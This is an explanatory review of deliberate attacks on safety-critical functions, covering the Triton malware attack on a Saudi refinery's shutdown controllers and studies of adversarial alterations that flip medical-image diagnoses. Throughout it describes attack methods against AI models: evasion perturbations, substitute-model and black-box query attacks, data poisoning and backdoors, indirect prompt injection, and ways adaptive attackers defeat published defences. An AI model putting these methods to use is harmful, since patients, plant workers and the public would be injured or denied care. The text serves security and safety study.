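# Deliberate attacks on the safety-critical functions of AI systems used for high-stakes decisions

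## What a safety-critical function is and why someone would attack it

AI systems now help decide whether a person receives a diagnosis, a warning, medical treatment or public support, and whether a machine stops before it hurts someone. In these systems, a safety-critical function is best defined as a part whose failure can injure people or deprive them of care, protection or support. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for the design of military systems, uses a narrower definition, which covers only functions whose failure leads directly to a mishap in the two most severe categories. The less severe of these starts at a permanent partial disability, three people hospitalized or a loss of one million dollars. That definition suits aircraft and munitions, but it leaves out harms such as a family going without food because a formula ranked them as less poor than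 they are.

One safety-critical function is the emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, which reads pressure or temperature sensors and closes valves when a reading passes a limit. Another is a hospital's cancer detector, typically a neural network trained on labelled scans, which marks the images a radiologist should look at again. A third is a welfare office's eligibility score, which estimates how poor a household is from its answers and records. The office pays the households on one side of a cut-off. The shutdown function does not have to contain AI, but engineers have studied its failures for longer than anyone has studied those of neural networks, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

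The same military standard defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional harm, so deliberate attacks fall outside the definition. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) describes the traditional division of labour, in which safety engineers protect the environment from the system and security engineers protect the system from the environment. An adversary, a person or group that deliberately tries to make a system fail or decide in their favour, gets past that division by attacking the system to harm, or profit from, the people around it.

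### Missed demands and false activations

A safety function can fail by not acting when it should, which is a missed demand, or by acting when it should not, which is a false activation. The process industry calls a missed demand a dangerous failure and a false activation a safe failure or spurious trip, as *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) explains. A false activation is considered safe because a plant that shuts down for no reason has still entered its safe state, the condition a system enters when it detects trouble. On most roads, a stopped car is also in a safe state.

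Engineers themselves doubt that false trips are "safe". Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, complains that engineers are often preoccupied with missed demands and barely know how to calculate the rate of false trips. Ye points out that false trips damage safety as well as production, because operators lose trust in the function and bypass it, sometimes permanently, and every restart gives people another chance to make a mistake. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, add cases in which the false activation is itself the hazard, such as an airbag that inflates while the car is moving.

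An attacker may want to cause either failure. Guidance from the University of York gives the example of a self-driving vehicle. Someone who falsifies the data reaching its speed planner could make it drive into obstacles that its sensors had detected, or could trigger the emergency brake at a chosen moment, such as in the middle of a junction. An attacker may also want either failure in the three examples above, though different people stand to gain.

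| Function | Missed demand, and who might want it | False activation, and who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown | Valves stay open as pressure rises; a saboteur | The plant stops without cause; an extortionist or a protester |
| Cancer detector | A tumour goes unmarked; an enemy of the patient, or a patient hiding an illness from an insurer | A healthy patient goes on to further procedures; a clinic that bills for them |
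| Eligibility score | A poor household receives nothing; an official steering aid elsewhere | A household that does not qualify receives aid; the household itself |

The last two rows also lack an obvious safe state. A detector that gives no result leaves the patient undiagnosed, and if a welfare office suspends payments whenever it suspects manipulation, it harms the people it exists to support.

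Reducing the risk of a missed demand tends to raise the risk of a false activation, and vice versa. Suppose a pipeline has two shutoff valves in series, either of which can stop the flow. The pair misses a demand only if both valves stick open, but it activates falsely if either one closes. If each valve closes spuriously at the same rate, the pair does so at twice that rate. Lundteigen and Rausand give the general rule for a group of n sensors or valves, any k of which can trigger the function. It implies that an adversary must corrupt k of them to cause a false activation and n − k + 1 to cause a missed demand. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, both numbers are two. For the pair of valves they are one and two, so the design that looks most cautious is the easiest to set off on purpose. These counts assume that the parts fail independently. That assumption doesn't hold in a common-cause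 failure, where one cause defeats several safeguards at once, such as an attack on software that all the sensors share.

An adversary who can only produce false activations may still cause a missed demand if operators bypass a function that trips too often. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US standards agency NIST, describes an early experiment with a similar result, in which false training examples led a spam filter to block legitimate mail so often that it was effectively useless.

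### Why a measured failure rate does not bound an attack

Suppose a cancer detector errs on one scan in a million, and a hospital network runs 10,000 scans a day through it. The expected number of errors is 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 a day, or about one every 100 days. Few people who read scans could match that accuracy. One in a million is also a familiar benchmark, and the Department of Defense generally reserves its level "improbable" for probabilities below it.

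Suppose an adversary finds a faint pattern that, when added to a scan, makes the detector miss a tumour nine times out of ten. The adversary can reuse the pattern, and adding it to ten scans a day would cause nine failures a day. Chance alone would take 900 days to produce that many. The detector hasn't changed, and the one-in-a-million figure was correct, but it only measured how often the detector fails by chance.

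A detector's failure rate is the probability that it fails on a scan x drawn from some population D, usually the one the test set came from. An adversary instead chooses a transformation A and submits A(x), so the relevant measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack has its intended effect. Images of the form A(x) may be so rare in D that no test set of realistic size contains one. The failure rate can therefore be one in a million while the attack success rate is close to one, and a larger test set drawn from D would not reveal the problem.

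Vassilev and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers built small, reusable alterations called "universal" perturbations. Each one causes errors when added to most images, and the researchers found that they carry over from one network design to another. With recent methods, an adversary who sees only the model's answers can typically find an alteration for a given image in fewer than 1,000 queries, whereas one who waited for the one-in-a-million error to turn up would need a million scans on average. The two figures come from different models, so their ratio isn't meaningful, but they show why random testing is a poor guide to how easily a directed search can find an error.

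The same caution applies to figures for defences, because an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Researchers designed adaptive attacks against 13 published defences and got around all 13. Two researchers had earlier bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs. A few techniques give a proven bound. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, comes with a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the result. However, the proof covers only some inputs, and the technique reduces accuracy on ordinary ones.

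### What the adversary wants, knows and can reach

The hypothetical adversary above had already found the alteration and could insert it into the scan. Whether that is realistic depends on the hospital. A threat model makes such assumptions explicit by stating what the adversary wants, knows and can reach.

Vassilev and colleagues sort adversaries' goals by the system property they violate. An availability attack keeps others from using the system, an integrity attack makes it produce the output the adversary prefers, and a privacy attack extracts information from it. For models that generate text or images, a fourth goal is misuse, which means getting around the restrictions the developer built in. Missed demands and false activations both fall mostly under integrity, so a useful threat model for a safety function has to name which of the two the adversary wants to cause.

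Attacks differ in how much the adversary knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the adversary knows the design but not the trained values. Black-box attacks are more practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because an adversary can train a substitute model, find a change to the input that works on the substitute, and try it on the target.

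An adversary may have access to the inputs, the training data, the source code, the model itself, or only the query interface. This access determines which of the following attacks they can carry out.

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output, without changing the model itself. The alteration may be too faint for a person to notice, or it may be a physical object placed in front of a camera. The attacker only needs to control the model's input.

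Data poisoning means planting false or crafted material in the data a model learns from. If the attacker wants to make the model worse overall, a drop in accuracy usually reveals the attack. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen cases, and a backdoor changes it only when a particular trigger is present, so testing on ordinary inputs may not reveal either one. As in the one-in-a-million problem, the failures are rare, but here an attacker has planted them in advance.

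Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text. The attacker places text in the model's input that the model treats as an instruction, against the intention of its user or operator. The NIST taxonomy covers indirect prompt injection separately. In this version, the text is in a document or web page that the model reads during a task, and the user never sees the text.

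Model poisoning, as Vassilev and colleagues call it, is tampering with a stored model directly rather than through its data. The attacker changes either the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) or code attached to the model. This requires deeper access than the other attacks, but a supplier has that access, and many organisations build on models that someone else trained.

### Motives

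Attacks on safety functions for money are well documented. In several US states, applicants for unemployment benefits had to pass a face check run by the identity service ID.me. In the second half of 2020, the company counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool the check, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks or presented deepfakes and other people's photographs. In a later case, US prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get false driving licences past the same service, as part of a fraud worth 2.5 million dollars. Attackers can also extort money by disabling a safety function. A hospital or a plant cannot wait long for its protection to be restored, and Menon and Vidalis regard safety-critical systems as inherently attractive targets for ransomware.

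For some adversaries, physical harm is the goal. Bloomfield and colleagues thought it credible in 2013 that attackers would target safety-critical systems to cause widespread damage or panic. A few years later, intruders planted the Triton malware in an industrial plant's emergency shutdown system.

An attack on a safety function can also prepare for a later attack. Around 2016, senders of malicious email tried to poison Gmail's spam filter with millions of messages so that later messages would get through. The poisoning itself did no damage. Researchers have proposed a similar attack on intrusion detectors in industrial plants. Engineers retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, so an adversary who imitates faulty sensors during retraining could train a detector to overlook a real attack later. This motive matters when ranking functions by the harm their failure directly causes,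 because disabling a safety function may cause no harm until the later attack.

A protester who wants to stop a machine in a public street has good reason to prefer a false activation of its safety function. Designers have already made the machine stop when it is unsure, so the protester only has to make it unsure.

Another motive is personal benefit, where the attacker is the person the decision is about, such as an applicant who wants aid or a patient who wants a particular diagnosis. Such people may not think of themselves as attackers, and they seldom need technical skill. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among them, which relied on cropping, masking and blurring instead of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Specialists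 disagree about whether anyone would go to even that much trouble to manipulate a medical image.

### Risk when the hazard can choose

A common way to rank the things an organisation needs to protect is the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which the US Department of Homeland Security has used for infrastructure. Threat is the probability that someone attacks, vulnerability is the probability that an attack would succeed, and consequence is the loss if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, raised several objections, among them that the formula leaves out correlations between its three factors. The most damaging objection is that a fixed probability of attack doesn't account for intelligent opponents, who choose what to attack based on what they learn, including what they learn about the defences.

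Suppose that two hospitals, A and B, run similar detectors, that a successful attack would harm 100 patients at either, and that half of all attempts succeed. Analysts put the probability that the adversary picks A at 0.8 and B at 0.2. The risk is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 patients at A and 10 at B, or 50 in all. The protection budget can lower the success probability by a total of 0.4 across the two hospitals. Spending it all on A reduces A's risk to 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 and the total to 18. Splitting it evenly leaves a success probability of 0.3 at each hospital and a total risk of 30. By the formula, then, it is better to spend everything on A. But an adversary who notices the new protection at A will attack B, where half of all attempts still succeed, and the expected harm will be 50 patients, the same as with no added protection. With the even split, the expected harm is 30 patients whichever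 hospital the adversary attacks.

Cox instead proposes that the defender work out the adversary's best response to each possible defence, then pick the defence for which that response does the least harm. In the example, that is the even split.

Ezell and colleagues defended the formula by arguing that an estimate of what an attacker will do is a probability like any other, conditional on what the analyst knows. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered that the relevant knowledge is the attacker's. In their example, plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and either would kill a million people at an undefended target. The defender can cut the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 at one target or to 200,000 at both. On those numbers the attacker will choose B, so the defender should defend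 only B's target. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 0.4 probability that it won't and the attacker will turn to A. Defending only B's target then saves 540,000 lives on average and defending both saves 576,000, so defending both is better, even though every probability the defender started with was right. Brown and Cox grant that the simple analysis holds when the attacker's research cannot change the probabilities much. If it could only move B's chance of success to 0.4 or 0.8 and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, B would remain the better plan whatever the attacker learned.

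They also point out that an attacker may wait until success is nearly certain, so the probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs" depends as much on the attacker's patience as on the target. An attacker with a copy of the cancer detection model, or with enough queries to it, can test alterations in private and submit only one that works. The formula's vulnerability term then approaches one, whatever the detector's average error.

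### Safety cases that cover attack

All this would have to appear in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements. Regulators require one for railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil installations, among others. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a safety case must cover attacks, a position they call security-informed safety and summarize as "if it's not secure, it's not safe". In their account, considering attacks changes the judgement of how likely each hazard is to end in an accident, because that judgement had assumed nobody would try to cause harm. The list of hazards stays the same, since the plant can still explode only in the ways it could before.

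To see what this would mean in practice, they went claim by claim through the outline of a safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. The description of the environment needs an explicit threat model, whereas engineers had tended to leave such assumptions unstated. Confidentiality becomes a safety matter, because leaked design details can help an attacker. The claim that the delivered device is equivalent to the one the evaluators tested is particularly significant for security, and small changes to a digital system could already make it hard to support. The claim that the device will remain safe in future has to allow for attackers who improve, which may shorten the time an operator can leave equipment in place. Some of the new requirements will conflict with the old ones, since a security control can interfere with a function that has to be available at all times.

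The principle has since become official advice in Britain. *Security-informed safety*, guidance from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), describes a safety case that leaves out security as "incomplete and unconvincing". But the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, still found little guidance on how to structure a single argument covering both when it published its own framework, *Security Informed Safety* (2025). *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies of the hidden problems that build up when developers take shortcuts, and concluded that the literature mostly treats the resulting safety and security problems separately.

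## The Triton attack on a plant's emergency shutdown system

In the Triton attack of 2017, intruders broke into a Saudi petrochemical plant and put malware into the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. The attack did not involve AI, but it is relevant here because it directly targeted a safety function. CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)*, an entry by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes it as the first attack to target such controllers.

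### Safety instrumented systems and layers of protection

Engineers call this kind of emergency shutdown function a safety instrumented system, and its safety controller decides when to stop the process. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that safety controllers work independently of the ordinary control system and that most can physically prevent that system from keeping the process running. The Saudi plant used Triconex controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric. In each one, three processors run the same program and vote on every output, and the controller takes a processor out of service if its output differs from the other two. The vote protects against a random fault in one processor, but not against a common-cause failure.

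A plant has several layers of protection. The ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures in their normal range, and alarms alert operators when it doesn't. If the operators don't correct the problem, the safety instrumented system stops the process. This system is often the last automatic barrier, though for some hazards a mechanical relief valve also opens by itself. If these barriers fail, only containment walls and emergency crews can limit the damage.

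Suppose a plant needs an emergency shutdown once every ten years, and its safety system fails one time in 1,000. The accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident in 10,000 years. An attacker who disables the safety system raises the rate to one in ten years. To cause an accident sooner, the attacker must also push the process into a dangerous condition. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), the US government's analysis of the malware, likewise concludes that Triton does nothing catastrophic by itself, because a safety system does not run the process, but that it could do great damage when combined with an attack on the process.

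### The intrusion and the two shutdowns

The US indictment does not name the plant. Hart Energy notes that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that earlier reports had identified it as Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea.

The intruders had entered the company's business network through a poorly configured firewall by May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which draws on public reports. They then moved to the plant's own networks, where they took over a workstation connected to the safety controllers.

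In June the intruders installed an early version of the malware on one controller. It set off an emergency shutdown within minutes, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. E&E News reports that Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and took it back to their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual. The engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after seven days while the intruders still had access.

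At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers carrying the malware began another shutdown. Control-room engineers saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the company searched more widely and found unexpected traffic between the business network and the plant's workstations. A team from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5 percent of Petro Rabigh, then found the malware. At first nobody could rule out an insider, and the investigators worried that the intruders had left behind something that would activate once they lost their connection.

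Idaho National Laboratory puts the second outage at ten days and the lost revenue at about 938,000 dollars. That sum is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's description of a complete shutdown, because E&E News puts the company's annual sales at more than nine billion dollars, or about 25 million a day. E&E News reports that only part of the complex stopped, but the lost-revenue estimate looks low even for a partial shutdown.

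The intruders tried to stay in the network after the investigators noticed them. They deleted traces of the malware, and when the company introduced a second login step, they adapted by finding a way to intercept the codes. They later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded to the attack, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

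The security company FireEye, which Petro Rabigh had hired, published its first account of the attack in December 2017 without naming the plant. The malware, known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan, gave the intruders remote control of the safety controllers and let them change what the controllers did.

Investigators initially had some reason to suspect Iran, because a group that security companies link to its government had also probed Petro Rabigh's networks. In October 2018, however, FireEye said with "high confidence" that TsNIIKhM, a Russian state research institute in Moscow, was behind the activity. It acknowledged that it had no specific evidence that the institute had built the malware itself. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware That Targets Industrial Systems* (2020). The Treasury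 held it responsible for the customized tools used to build the malware, according to a law firm's summary, Willkie's *OFAC designates Russian institution responsible for Triton malware cyberattacks* (2020).

In March 2022 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* lists the charges as conspiracy to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage one, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. They remain allegations. Later that month the Treasury sanctioned Gladkikh and the institute's director and deputy director, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Russian research center blamed for Trisis malware*.

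### What the attackers wanted

Both shutdowns were false activations, since the plant was running normally each time. It is unclear whether the attackers intended them. They may have been preparing to cause physical damage by removing the last automatic barrier, trying to force costly shutdowns, or building a capability for later use.

The indictment supports the first of these explanations. It alleges that the conspirators designed the malware to make the safety system behave unsafely while it appeared to work normally, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. The Triconex controllers protected the burners and the sulfur recovery units, where a malfunction could have caused explosions or released toxic gas. According to Tripwire, FireEye also pointed out that the intruders could already have shut down the plant through its ordinary control system. They attacked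 the safety controllers anyway, which FireEye took as a sign that they wanted to do as much damage as possible.

But the malware alone could not have caused physical damage. The intruders had also breached the control system, so they may have been able to make the process itself dangerous, but neither the FBI nor the Justice Department describes them trying to. Dragos adds that such an attacker must know which parts of the process would have no mechanical protection once the safety function was removed, and doubts that anyone could learn this by spying on networks alone.

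In December 2017, Dragos considered a shutdown the more likely use of malware like this, because it takes less knowledge. An unexplained trip can also keep a plant closed for a long time while engineers look for the cause, as happened in June. Dragos was judging what is easiest for attackers in general, but the evidence from Petro Rabigh suggests that these attackers did not want a shutdown. They had stopped the plant once in June, yet they went on to install an updated version of the malware. Sources told E&E News that the August shutdown appeared to be unintended, and the FBI attributes it to bugs in the malware.

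FireEye, as quoted by Security Affairs, had "moderate confidence" that the attacker "was developing the capability to cause physical damage" and had shut the plant down inadvertently. According to E&E News's sources, the intruders meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment. Some observers thought the intruders had chosen Petro Rabigh as a convenient place to practise, partly because an attack ordered by the Kremlin made little sense when relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving.

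The group's later activity fits this explanation. The Justice Department alleges that the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States between February and July 2018, and tried and failed to hack the company that owned them. FireEye found the same group inside a second critical infrastructure facility, which it did not name. The Treasury said the institute had looked for weaknesses at at least 20 US electric facilities in 2019, according to ExecutiveGov's *Treasury Orders Sanctions on Russian Research Institute Over Malware*.

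One objection to the practice theory is that the malware would have had limited use elsewhere. Its makers had tailored it to the exact controller model and software version at Petro Rabigh, and Dragos thought that adapting it even to another plant with the same controllers would be extremely difficult. The experience would still have been useful, and the FBI warned in 2022 that someone could design a similar attack against other manufacturers' safety systems.

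A deliberate shutdown is the least convincing of the three explanations. The other two are hard to tell apart, because a group that wanted the ability to cause an explosion later would have done much the same things as one that had already decided to cause one. The public evidence does not settle whether anyone had made that decision.

### What made the attack possible and what limited it

Ideally, a safety system has little or no network connection to the rest of the plant. But Dragos explains that many operators put it on the same network as the ordinary controls, because this saves wiring and lets both systems share sensor data. An intruder who reaches that network can then attack the safety controllers directly. Operators can instead install a firewall that lets data out but blocks changes, though engineers then have to walk to the safety workstation to change a program. Another option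 is to separate the networks completely, which prevents operators from using the safety system's data to run the process.

A Triconex controller also has a physical key. Nobody can reprogram the controller while the key is in the "run" position, but anyone with access to its network may be able to while the key is in the "program" position. At Petro Rabigh, some controllers were in program mode during normal operation, and the attackers could overwrite only those. Leaving a controller in program mode is bad practice, but ICS-CERT acknowledges that some plants change so often that engineers have to reprogram the safety systems frequently.

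Dragos wrote in December 2017 that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products, but Schneider Electric's own investigation later found that it had used a previously unknown one. The company fixed the vulnerability in a product version released in June 2018. Almost four years later, the FBI noted that some plants were still using older versions.

The operators also had chances to notice the intrusion. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 signs before the August shutdown and judged 14 of them relatively likely to be noticed. The June shutdown should have been the clearest warning, but the engineers were looking for an equipment fault. When a safety function trips without an apparent cause, engineers need to consider an attack as a possible explanation.

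The controllers' own consistency checking stopped the attack when the program code on the redundant processors failed a validation check and the controllers moved to their safe state. CircleID (2017) quotes FireEye's account that this "automatically shutdown the industrial process" and led the owner to investigate. The fail-safe design worked as intended, stopping the plant when the controllers could no longer verify their own state, but only because the malware had bugs. ICS-CERT warned in 2017 that it had no reason to think the malware's developers hadn't fixed them since.

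To address these weaknesses, the FBI recommends that safety systems have isolated networks, one-way links for any data that has to leave, locked cabinets, and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller's key is in the program position.

### The 2025 guidance on AI in industrial plants

Plants like Petro Rabigh can now add AI to their operational technology, the systems that monitor and control their equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives advice on doing so. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with the FBI, the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies have not revised it since.

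On emergency shutdown and similar functions, the guidance states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It gives their unreliability as the reason, particularly that they can invent plausible but false information. It lists prompt injection and other attacks separately, and warns that attackers could manipulate AI to bypass safety measures. The advice would therefore hold even without attacks, and the case for it is stronger when an adversary can choose the model's input.

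The guidance is less strict about smaller predictive models. It says some modern controllers already run them for tasks such as spotting anomalies and "maintaining a known safe state", but warns that AI may not meet the safety standards that plants require. It says language models are typically found on business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. False information from them could still lead decision-makers to run the plant in unsafe conditions.

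CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want plants to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for doing so. Human approval makes sense for less urgent changes, but an emergency shutdown often can't wait for it, and the operators at Petro Rabigh would have seen no reason to approve one. These are reasons to leave the shutdown decision to conventional logic, separate from the AI.

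Some of the advice would also have applied to Triton. The guidance recommends sending data out of the plant to the AI over giving the AI a permanent connection into the plant's network. With such a connection, even a tool that only predicts when a pump needs maintenance could give an intruder a route to the equipment. The guidance also advises operators to train staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, and to keep up the skills they need to run the plant without the AI.

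The guidance is voluntary, and many operators have yet to fix older and simpler weaknesses. Greig (2026) describes recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or no password, and shared a network with other systems.

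## Medical images altered to change a diagnosis or a payment

A clinic that sends an image to a diagnostic model already controls the model's input, so it doesn't need to break into a network as the intruders at Petro Rabigh did to reach the safety controllers. An insurer may also pay the clinic according to the model's answer. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2019, first version 2018), Finlayson, Chung and colleagues argued that incentives like this one expose medicine to evasion attacks more than most fields. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues then made the case to doctors and policymakers in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (*Science*, March 2019), which covers images less and billing more.

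### The incentive argument

The argument starts from how much money depends on classifications. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and insurers often base what they pay for a visit on the diagnosis and treatment codes the doctor enters. Drug approvals also depend on classifications, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) increasingly accepts measurements from medical images as evidence that a drug works. One study put the median revenue from a cancer drug at $1.67 billion four years after approval.

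The people who supply the data already shape it to get the answer they want. Some doctors practise "upcoding", billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Finlayson and colleagues describe medical fraud as a $250 billion industry, but they also give an example that is hard to call fraud, in which doctors choose accurate codes that insurers are less likely to reject. The Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors not to enter the code for metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination. It suggested billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

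The authors also argued that software would make more of these decisions. Insurers were already using machine learning to screen claims in 2019. The authors expected insurers to start requiring a model to confirm a diagnosis from an image before they paid, and regulators to let models measure the results of clinical trials.

The last premise is that a small alteration can change a model's answer without being visible to an auditor. If someone submitted a sicker patient's picture instead, an insurer could detect the swap by comparing it with the real patient's earlier images, because retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as individual as fingerprints. A faintly altered picture of the real patient would pass that check. Specialists also disagree about many borderline images, so an attacker who altered only those would be very hard to catch by asking another doctor.

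Several parties could have a reason to alter medical images. A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If insurers responded to such cases by having a model check a photograph of every mole before surgery, a dishonest dermatologist would want the model to report melanoma in healthy patients, which is a false activation. A company testing a cancer drug could alter the scans taken after treatment so that the tumours appeared to have shrunk. An insurer that had to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirmed the disease would have a reason to alter mildly positive images so that the model missed the disease, which is a missed demand.

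Most of this described health care as it already was, but the argument depends on a forecast that insurers and regulators would let image models make decisions.

### Tests on three image classifiers

To test whether faint alterations work on medical images, Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers from public data and modelled them on well-known published systems. The eye classifier detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. The chest classifier detects collapsed lungs in X-rays, and the skin classifier distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. The team started each classifier from the same freely available network, which had been trained on everyday photographs, and retrained it on medical images.

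The team tried a faint change spread over the whole image and a visible patch that covers part of the image and works on any picture. They ran each attack with full access to the classifier, and again with access only to a substitute they had trained separately. They call the attack through a substitute "black-box", but "gray-box" is a better description because the substitute had the same design as the target. They suggest that real attackers would know the design because most published medical classifiers start from one of a few standard networks.

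| Images | Eye: accuracy | Chest: accuracy | Skin: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint change, attacker has the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint change, attacker has a substitute | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, attacker has the model | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, attacker has a substitute | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real image, for comparison | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

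The comparison patches came from real images that the model had assigned most confidently to the wrong diagnosis. They did far less damage than the calculated patches, so covering part of the picture does not by itself explain the result. The models' confidence averaged between 90 and 96 percent on unaltered images and 100 percent on images with a faint change made with full access to the model. If a hospital had asked a doctor to check only the cases where the model was unsure, the doctor would not have checked any of these altered images.

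In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems* (2023), an attack cut a model's accuracy on microscope images of breast tissue from 98.90 to 10.99 percent.

### Why a faint change can reverse a diagnosis

A classifier of this kind gives each image a score and reports one diagnosis if the score is above a threshold and the other if it is below. Images that score exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary. To change the diagnosis, an attacker has to alter an image enough to move it across that boundary.

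Suppose a simple model scores a photograph of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, by adding up half of the pixels and subtracting the other half. It classifies the photograph as melanoma if the score is above zero, and a photograph of a harmless mole scores −50. An attacker who knows the model can brighten each added pixel by 0.01 and darken each subtracted pixel by the same amount. Hardly anyone would notice, but all 10,000 changes raise the score, so it rises by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, to +50, and the model classifies the mole as melanoma. If each pixel changed by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes would cancel out. The score would typically move by about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, and the diagnosis would stay the same.

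Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but the usual explanation is that they behave much like one when the changes to an image are small. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel moves the score. Chance almost never produces a pattern of changes that follows the gradient. In the *Science* article, added noise changed a mole's classification from a confident "benign" to a confident "malignant", and Finlayson and colleagues say that such noise has a near-zero probability of occurring naturally.

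### Alterations that mislead radiologists too

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) point out in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that faint noise leaves the visible anatomy unchanged, so a radiologist who reviews the image may notice that the model's answer doesn't match it. Their study at the University of Pittsburgh and an earlier one from Israel tested attacks that change what a radiologist sees by inserting or removing signs of disease. Both teams used generative networks, a type of AI that learns to produce realistic images.

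In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) added cancerous-looking nodules to healthy patients' lung CT scans and removed real nodules from sick patients' scans. Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that anyone had altered them. The team gave the same scans to a lung cancer model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017.

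| Scans | Wrong diagnoses by radiologists | Wrong diagnoses by software |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with cancer | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Unaltered, without cancer | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Cancer inserted | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |

These counts from the paper are per patient and combine the three radiologists' readings. The paper's summary gives slightly more dramatic results, with a 94 percent error rate for radiologists on the removals and a claim that the software failed on every altered scan. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion. The radiologists thought all the inserted cancers needed follow-up and a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

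The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60 percent of the insertions and 87 percent of the removals, though each figure is based on only 15 readings of five scans. They also mistook some genuine scans for fakes and had little confidence in their own judgements, so Mirsky and colleagues suspect that a radiologist in a real hospital might not report their doubts. But when the researchers used a cruder method that pasted in a nodule, one of the same radiologists recognised all ten fakes.

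Zhou and colleagues in Pittsburgh used mammograms from 1,284 women. Their software was much weaker even before the attack, recognising only 44 of 74 cancer images and 319 of 364 normal ones. They measured the attack's success only on images the software had classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer changed the software's answer on 42 of the 44 cancer images, and inserting them changed it on 209 of the 319 normal ones, for an overall success rate of 69.1 percent.

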